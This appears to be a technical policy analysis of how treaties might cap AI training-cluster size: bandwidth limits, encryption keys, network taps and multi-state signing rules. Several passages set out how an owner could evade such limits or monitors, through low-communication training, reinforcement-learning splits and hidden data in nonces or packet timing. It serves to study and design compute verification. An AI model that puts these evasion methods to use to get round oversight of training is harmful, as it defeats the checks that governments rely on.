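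Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider ten seconds a reasonable length for a training step. Each copy of the model would then send an average of 134 gigabytes per second, well within the 7,200 that a rack's network cards can send together. Under the cap, a run of 235,000 steps, about as many as DeepSeek-V3 needed, would take 10,000 years.

Distance between the groups matters much less than bandwidth. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at more than 96 percent of the speed it had reached in a single data centre. A limit therefore has to cover the cables that leave a data centre as well as those inside it.

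### What happened with the H800

The United States has already tried limiting link speed, though far more mildly. Its export rules of October 2022 covered accelerators that combined high computing speed with connections of 600 gigabytes per second or more. NVIDIA responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The H800 did AI arithmetic as fast as the H100, but its NVLink ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, counting both directions.

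DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months. To work around the slower links, its engineers avoided tensor parallelism, sent each token to experts on at most four servers, and scheduled data transfers to run during computation. V3 was competitive with the leading models of the time. By then the US government had dropped link speed as a criterion and banned sales of the H800 to China.

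The H800 is good evidence that engineers can work around halved link speeds. It is much weaker evidence about a limit on cluster size, because the rules let buyers connect as many H800s as they liked. If DeepSeek could have connected only 256, the same run would have taken about 15 months. A cap of 1 megabyte per second would also make a Blackwell network card 100,000 times slower, even if a single accelerator had the whole allowance.

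### An experiment with four accelerators

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested whether such a strict cap would separate training from inference. They connected two servers, each with two A100s, over a 100-gigabit Ethernet link and recorded the traffic between them.

The training tests used Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and a small mixture-of-experts model. Both runs averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers. In a separate comparison, training averaged about 1 gigabyte per second, 100,000 times the roughly 10 kilobytes per second for inference split across the servers. Image generation came closest to the proposed threshold of 1 megabyte per second, peaking at 700 kilobytes per second with one request every two seconds. Text and video generation stayed well below the threshold. Each video clip takes so long to compute that the servers send little data per second.

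The researchers then tried to evade the limit, as an owner might. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo, a method in which the servers work separately and exchange results only once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the monitor still detected the run because each exchange produced a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes per second.

The comparison probably overstates how visible both training methods are. The ordinary run split the model's parameters across both servers and had to collect them again at every step, so it sent parameters as well as gradients. The DiLoCo run did not compress its exchanges or spread them out. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it a naive bypass attempt and describe their security testing as minimal. The monitor was software on the owner's own machines, and the models were small enough to fit on one or two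 accelerators, whereas production systems spread a model over dozens. The experiment supports the claim that ordinary training is easy to recognise by its traffic volume, but it doesn't settle whether a careful owner could stay under the threshold.

### Training with little communication

Low-communication training saves bandwidth in two ways: the groups exchange data less often, and they send less each time.

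DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, does the first. Each group holds a full copy of the model and trains it on its own data for a few hundred steps. Suppose one parameter starts at 0.50, and after 500 steps four groups have it at 0.44, 0.47, 0.42 and 0.47. The average change is −0.05, so with plain averaging all four would restart from 0.45. DiLoCo treats the average change as a gradient and adds momentum, so that changes in the same direction build up from one exchange to the next. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) notes that this works much better than plain averaging.

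Training methods that exchange data less often undermine the US government's example from 2023. If two of its 256-accelerator groups trained a trillion-parameter model together, exchanging gradients at every step would take more than six years in total, but exchanging only once every 500 steps would take less than five days.

The second saving comes from compression. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divided each update into blocks of 4,096 values and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change took 2 bits for its size and 12 for its position, so a block shrank from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Each group kept what it had not sent and added it to its next update, so small changes were delayed rather than lost.

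Applied to the 671-billion-parameter model with ten-second steps, these methods would reduce what each copy has to send as follows:

| Method | Data per exchange | Average rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange at every step, 16-bit numbers | 1,342 GB | 134 GB/s |
| Exchange every 500 steps | 1,342 GB | 268 MB/s |
| Exchange every 500 steps, with Covenant-72B's compression | 18 GB | 3.7 MB/s |

DiLoCo alone would fit within the US government's limit of 1,000 megabytes per second. With compression, it would also fit easily within the 125 megabytes per second that Lucid Computing proposes for a rack, though that design has other barriers to communication between racks. Only Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit would still slow the run. Training would take about four times as long with two copies of the model, and longer with more copies, because each copy also has to receive the others' updates.

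Requiring encryption keys without capping traffic would not prevent low-communication training across groups. Every group has to take in data from outside devices and send results to them, and an owner could send compressed updates along the same route. Encryption stops groups from exchanging data directly at full speed, but the limit on low-communication training depends on how tightly the remaining traffic is capped.

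The last row of the table combines savings that nobody has demonstrated together at that size. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) finds that a single compression method reaches a factor of about 64 before training suffers, so slow links also require infrequent exchanges. It adds that developers must recheck the model's quality for each combination. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that, in tests with eight groups, going from 500 to 1,000 steps between exchanges kept the hardware busier but worsened perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 22.7 to 28.2.

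### How large these runs have become

Covenant-72B is the largest finished model from this kind of training. About 20 groups at a time, each with at least eight B200s, trained the 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, exchanging updates over ordinary internet connections every 30 steps. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a data centre on almost twice as much text. But Llama 2 dates from 2023 and was far behind the frontier by 2026.

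Lidin and colleagues report that exchanging updates took 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of training, with each participant limited to 110 megabits per second up and 500 down. These figures are hard to reconcile, because each update is still about 2 gigabytes after compression, and downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits per second takes ten minutes. The limit may have applied to each accelerator separately. For a cap, the volume of data matters more than the speed of the connection. Each participant sent about 1.6 megabytes per second on average and received 30. Under a cap of 1 megabyte per second in each direction, one round of downloads would take ten and a half hours, and the run would be about 30 times slower.

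Two other projects have used larger models but give weaker evidence. 0G, a company that sells decentralised computing, says that its DiLoCoX system handled a 107-billion-parameter model with 357 times the communication efficiency of ordinary all-reduce. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a two-day test of a 100-billion-parameter model on 48 A100s in five US data centres. The test covered only 1.1 billion tokens, too few to show much about the quality of a finished model.

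DiLoCo needs a full copy of the model in every group, so a small group's memory limits the size of the model. Eight Blackwell accelerators have room to train about 96 billion parameters. Orion-100B avoided this limit by having each accelerator hold only a slice of the model and pass its intermediate results, compressed by a factor of 64, to the next one. Training ran about 65 percent as fast as it would on accelerators in one place. A strict cap would still be a serious obstacle, because its A100s had a median upload speed of 107 megabytes per second.

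The largest of these runs used about a thousandth of the computation behind the leading models, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The paper considers much larger runs technically feasible and says the main obstacle is gathering enough accelerators from volunteers and small companies. An owner under a cluster limit does not have that problem, because it already has the accelerators in its own buildings and only needs to make them work together.

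This would make training less efficient. Epoch AI estimates that going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the computation, and naively extends this to a sixfold penalty for 10,000 groups. By the same rule, 100,000 H100s in groups of 72 would do the work of about 24,000 in a single cluster, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would take four months instead of one. In pods of 9,000, the penalty would be only a factor of 1.6. The rule is based on small experiments, so the true penalty could be quite different.

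Developers also have reasons to improve these methods that are unrelated to evading a treaty. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo lets groups of accelerators continue training without waiting for each other, so most of a large cluster keeps working when some accelerators fail. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, dividing them into eight groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40 to 80 percent. The method reached quality comparable to standard training. If large companies adopt it for reliability, the software an evader needs will become common.

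### What a strict cap would cost an evader

Rahman simulated an owner who hides many small groups of accelerators, each no more powerful than 16 H100s, and trains across them over ordinary internet connections for up to two years. At 100 megabits per second, hardware for a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $31 million, roughly three times as much as in one cluster. At 10 megabits per second (1.25 megabytes per second), which is close to Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit, the hardware costs $2.8 billion.

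That is the best evidence that a strict cap would work, although Rahman rejects bandwidth caps because nobody could stop hidden sites from buying faster connections. This is a good objection for hidden sites, but it is weaker for a declared data centre, where the verifier knows which cables to cap.

At larger scales, model quality also suffers. Rahman estimates that a run of 10²⁶ operations is possible at 100 megabits per second for $3.8 billion, but that the model would be no better than one from a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in one place. Part of the loss comes from limited memory, which forces the owner to train a smaller model for too long. He therefore recommends limiting the memory of unregistered groups as well as their speed, which he estimates would add about 50 percent to the cost of a 10²⁵ run. A cluster limit that counts only accelerators would not account for memory.

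Rahman extrapolates the simulation's penalties from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 groups to models 10 to 300 times larger. The dollar figures also do not apply directly to racks of 72, which have much more memory than his hidden groups.

Sceptics think the trend already makes limits on connections a poor use of effort. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a warning by Ramiah and colleagues that the usefulness of such limits is "increasingly questionable", because large-scale training can now manage with a hundredth of the bandwidth. The warning is right about a loose cap. But a hundredth of 134 gigabytes per second is more than a thousand times what the strictest proposal allows, and closing that gap requires the untested combinations. O'Gara and colleagues expect better decentralised training to do the most damage to cluster limits and to checks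 on what a cluster is computing, and less to schemes that license or locate each accelerator.

### Reinforcement learning

The calculations so far concern pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely.

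Generating attempts is inference, and accelerators can do it without exchanging gradients. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, this work is easier to spread over many sites than pre-training. In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect's RL run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the accelerators generating attempts did four times as much computation as those updating the model. This kind of RL can also tolerate delay, because accelerators can generate attempts with a version of the model that is several updates old.

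An owner could therefore update the model in one rack and generate attempts in many others, each of which would look much like a rack serving customers. The attempts are text and fit within even a strict cap. The new parameters are harder to get out of the first rack. For a 671-billion-parameter model they total 1,342 gigabytes, which would take 15.5 days to send at 1 megabyte per second, or three hours at 125 megabytes per second.

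This makes the limit on outgoing traffic more important than the limit on incoming traffic, and makes exemptions for loading models dangerous. Owners who may load a model at full speed from any source can also distribute a new version after every update. If they have to load it through a server that the verifier trusts, a steady series of slightly different models would reveal the scheme.

LoRA would weaken even the limit on outgoing traffic. If the matrices it adds were a thousandth of the model's size, sending them out of the first rack would take 22 minutes at 1 megabyte per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither RL nor LoRA, and they say their limit may fail for both. An owner who already has a strong model could probably keep improving it under a cap that made pre-training a new one impractical.

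### Lawful work that needs large groups

A strict cap works only if ordinary inference stays within one group, and some of it does not. Large mixture-of-experts models run most cheaply when the operator spreads the experts over many accelerators and handles many requests at once. DeepSeek's original design for serving V3 used groups of at least 320 H800s to generate answers. A cap that confined each group to one server would rule out this design, and so would a cap of 72 accelerators. Newer accelerators have more memory, however, and could serve the model in smaller groups.

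Operators also often read the question on one group of accelerators and write the answer on another. The first group must send the second its working memory of the text, called the key-value cache. For DeepSeek-V3 this is about 70 kilobytes per token, so a question of 32,000 tokens produces 2.2 gigabytes. A Blackwell network card sends that in 0.02 seconds, but the transfer would take 18 seconds at 125 megabytes per second and 37 minutes at 1 megabyte per second. Operators could keep both stages in one group, but would lose some efficiency.

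Image services, which came closest to the limit in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, would suffer too. So would weather simulation and other scientific computing on accelerators.

Keys handle these cases better than a fixed cap because the verifier can approve a larger group for a particular service. But the keys don't control what the group computes. At the speed an H100 sustains in training, 320 accelerators could perform 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. One treaty proposal that Rahman discusses would ban training at that level.

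## Who holds the keys, and whether rival states could accept them

A verifier who can approve a larger group can also refuse one. If every cluster needs outside approval, a political dispute, a technical fault or an attack on the approval service could stop the owner's large jobs. Few governments would want a rival to have that power over their data centres.

### Who approves a cluster

Approval by an outside service gives the verifier the most control. The verifier learns the size of every cluster before the job starts and can withhold keys from any device the owner has reported lost. But even a short outage would leave some clusters unable to replace failed accelerators. The service would also attract attackers, who could block new clusters by taking it offline. Petrie and Aarne list the theft of authorisation keys among the threats.

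If each module stores its own table of keys, a job can start without waiting for a response from an outside party. The module's firmware then has to enforce the limit, and the verifier no longer learns which clusters exist. The verifier also cannot withdraw a compromised device's key until the owner installs a new table, which a dishonest owner would delay.

Certificates that expire give the owner a reason to return to the issuer. Petrie and Aarne suggest periodic licences that each specify the oldest firmware version a device may run. An isolated data centre could receive licences through a data diode, which passes data in only one direction, so no data could leave through it.

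The hard choice is how long a certificate should last. An owner with 100,000 H100s and a new three-month certificate could finish about three runs of 10²⁶ operations after the verifier had decided to stop it. With a one-week certificate, the owner could not finish even one run, but a week-long fault in the approval service would halt every cluster. The module also needs a clock that the owner cannot turn back, or it could count processor cycles instead. Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner might then leave devices idle to save up permitted time.

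*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion to Petrie and Aarne's paper, describes how several states could share control. The approvers would be major states or blocs, and all of them would have to sign any change to the rules. The rules would expire after a set time, such as three months, but a majority of the approvers could extend them, so no single state could block everyone's use of their accelerators.

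If only two rival states can sign, a majority requires both. Suppose states A and B want to limit each other's clusters and can bring in a third party, C. The table shows what different signing rules would mean for A.

| Signatures needed | Who can stop A's clusters | Who can let A exceed the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A or B | Only A | A alone |
| A and B | B alone | A and B together |
| Any two of A, B and C | B and C together | A with either B or C |

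If either signature is enough, there is no limit. If both are necessary, each state can shut down the other's large clusters. A two-of-three rule avoids both problems, but only if A and B both trust C. (When *k* of *n* votes can pass a change, the 2025 paper gives *n* − *k* as the number that lets a state block one. The correct number is one higher: under a two-of-three rule, a single vote blocks nothing.)

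A better arrangement for two rivals might be to require both signatures to change the limit, but only one to extend it. B could then keep A from exceeding the limit without being able to stop the clusters A already has. The main weakness, according to the companion paper, is that after both states agree on a stricter limit, A could secretly extend the old one and keep using it in some data centres. Devices could report which rules they are running and refuse to return to older ones, but A might claim that some devices had been lost in transit. Another remedy is to keep each state's signing key in a device that numbers every signature, so that the state cannot approve two conflicting sets of rules. The paper leaves the details to further research.

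Modules could also permit small clusters permanently, whatever the approvers decide. This would make a refusal less damaging, but Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could fix a security flaw in such a fallback without the owner's cooperation. Major states would probably still reject a system that could shut them out of frontier research indefinitely.

A more serious danger is that A might find a way around its own modules and then refuse to sign anything for B, leaving only B bound by the limit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that even the possibility of this could make enforced rules unacceptable to key states. Agreements based on verification alone are probably more stable, according to the paper, because a state that detects cheating can respond at once by abandoning its own restraint. This favours taps over keys, and taps also offer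 less opportunity for sabotage. A passive splitter cannot alter the traffic, whereas a module on the data path could stop a cluster on a hidden signal or introduce errors that are hard to trace. Petrie and Aarne compare the second kind of sabotage to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

### Hidden data in encrypted output

The owner can check everything a network tap sends to the verifier. Checking an encryption module is harder because its output looks random to anyone without the key, and a cluster limit works only if the owner does not have the key. A module designed to leak secrets could therefore hide them in place of random bits.

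Random nonces leave the most room for hidden data. Three 96-bit nonces can carry a 256-bit session key, and anyone who knows how the key is hidden could then decrypt all the traffic under it. With 256-byte packets, the nonces in a Blackwell accelerator's NVLink traffic could carry 42 gigabytes of hidden data per second. An eavesdropper would still have to obtain the packets, but a verifier with taps inside the data centre would already be collecting some of them.

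Using packet numbers as nonces closes this channel, and designers need to do this anyway to avoid repeating nonces. AES-GCM then has only one correct output, including the authentication tag, for a given key, packet number and message.

The session key itself could still be a trap. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol the module generates it alone, so a dishonest module could pick a key that looks random but that its manufacturer can predict. Cryptographers have a standard remedy for this kind of problem, which is to have both sides contribute:

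1. The module picks a secret number and gives the owner a hash of it.
2. The owner replies with a random number of its own.
3. The module derives the session key from both numbers. The owner cannot work out the key from the hash, and the manufacturer cannot predict it without the owner's number.
4. When the job is over and the key no longer opens any link, the module reveals its secret number. The owner derives the key, decrypts a sample of recorded packets and checks that they contain only what the accelerators sent.

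The module must not reveal its number too early. Otherwise the owner could decrypt updates recorded in one cluster and load them into another, and this transfer might be fast enough for low-communication training.

This procedure does not prevent a module from signalling through the timing of packets. By sending some packets slightly late, a module could hide one bit in every million. At 3.5 billion packets per second, it could leak a 256-bit key in less than a tenth of a second. Active taps could even out the timing, but Cankaya expects them to disrupt the faster links inside the data centre more than the links that leave it. The owner's best defence is therefore probably to control what leaves the building, since an outsider cannot use a leaked key without the encrypted traffic.

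### Encrypted links and network taps

A tap on an encrypted link can still record how much data passes, when, and between which devices. But the verifier cannot compare the contents with a rerun of the declared job, so it cannot tell a hidden gradient from permitted traffic.

Cankaya argues that a verifier can sometimes read encrypted traffic from a tap, because session keys are usually on the server's host processor, where the owner can save them and hand them over later. Confidential computing is an exception because it hides the keys from the owner. If the hardware creates temporary keys and never releases them, neither the owner nor the manufacturer can recover them afterwards. A cluster limit also has to hide the keys from the owner, so it creates the same problem for taps.

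One solution is to leave the tapped links unencrypted, but this would mean giving up the requirement for keys on those links. Another is to check the traffic inside the protected hardware, but rival states might not trust the company that made it. Cankaya also mentions an active tap that decrypts and re-encrypts the data, which would be more complex and probably slow the link.

Revealing the keys after the job would allow both methods on the same link. With one 32-byte key per sender, the keys for 100,000 accelerators would take up only 3.2 megabytes. The verifier would need the hash from step 1 and the owner's number before the job began. Otherwise, a dishonest owner might construct an AES-GCM packet that passes the tag check under two different keys and decrypts to different contents, then reveal the false key. The verifier would learn of a violation only after the job had finished.

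For now, the conflict mostly concerns NVIDIA's newer systems. In April 2026, Cankaya wrote that accelerators from Google, Amazon, AMD, Cerebras and Groq did not encrypt the links between them, and that most frontier AI computing still ran on unencrypted internal networks.

### What one broken module exposes

In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, all of a sender's recipients share its session key. AES-GCM uses the same key to create and check authentication tags, so anyone who can read a sender's packets can also forge them. In a cluster of 64 devices that all communicate with each other, an owner who broke into one module would obtain all 64 session keys and could then read all the cluster's traffic and send data as any member.

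As a partial remedy, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally sign a hash of the hashes of its earlier transmissions, using a private key that its recipients do not have. A recipient that had accepted forged packets would find that its record did not match the signed hash. Lost packets would also cause a mismatch, so the protocol would have to allow for them.

The signature arrives only after the data, so a Blackwell accelerator that checked one every second could take in up to 900 gigabytes of forged data between checks. Signatures also do not stop the owner from reading traffic with stolen keys. The owner could also extract the broken module's private key and use it to sign and send an unauthorised accelerator's results under that module's name. Signatures therefore do more to protect the other members from impersonation than to protect the limit on cluster size.

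A separate key for each pair of devices would limit the damage from a compromised module to 126 of the cluster's 4,032 connections, but a sender would have to encrypt the same data 63 times to reach every other device. Approving only the connections that a job needs would take less work. In a ring, a compromised module would have only two session keys, its own and that of the neighbour that sends to it.

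### What a remote party can verify today

The best public evidence on checking an encrypted NVLink system from outside is Yin and Wang's study of a server with eight B300s. Fabric Manager, a program that runs on the host, divides the accelerators into groups of one, two, four or eight and sets up the NVLink switches for each group. Activating a group takes 10 to 20 seconds.

Yin and Wang ran two confidential virtual machines at the same time, with two accelerators each. Each machine could see only its own pair. In a test of one pair, the driver reported that NVLink encryption was on, and data moved between the accelerators at 510 gigabytes per second.

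Besides attestation, a customer can check that the NVLink connections visible from its machine are working. Neither check covers Fabric Manager or the switches' routes, so a verifier who relied on these groups to limit cluster size would be trusting software that the owner controls.

The routes would matter much less if the verifier controlled the link keys, because a device that received a misdirected packet couldn't read it. The verifier would instead need each accelerator to sign a list of the devices whose keys it had loaded. Yin and Wang don't mention such a list among the evidence available today. They suggest closing the gap they found by running Fabric Manager in a virtual machine that customers can check and by signing the routing tables.

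The researchers lost access to the server before they could run a job on all eight accelerators or test collective operations. They also left the network between servers for later work, though a limit on large clusters depends on it.

### Replacing the public-key cryptography

Modules also need public-key cryptography to exchange session keys and check permits, and that cryptography may be broken while the hardware is still in use. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on some of the lattice problems behind the newest US public-key standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, concludes that attacking the standards this way would take far more computation than earlier attacks, but that improvements to the attack are likely. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said that it remained confident in the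 standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

The older methods that those standards replace are a more pressing concern. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that AI companies have told the US government about discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though officials see no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

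An encryption module could easily become equipment of that kind if its public-key method were fixed in silicon. A replaceable method needs protection too. A module accepts new firmware only with a valid signature, so an attacker who could forge signatures could install their own replacement. CIRG recommends designs that allow quick replacement and combinations of methods based on different mathematics. If a module required two signatures of different types from the start, an attacker who broke one type still could not install new firmware.
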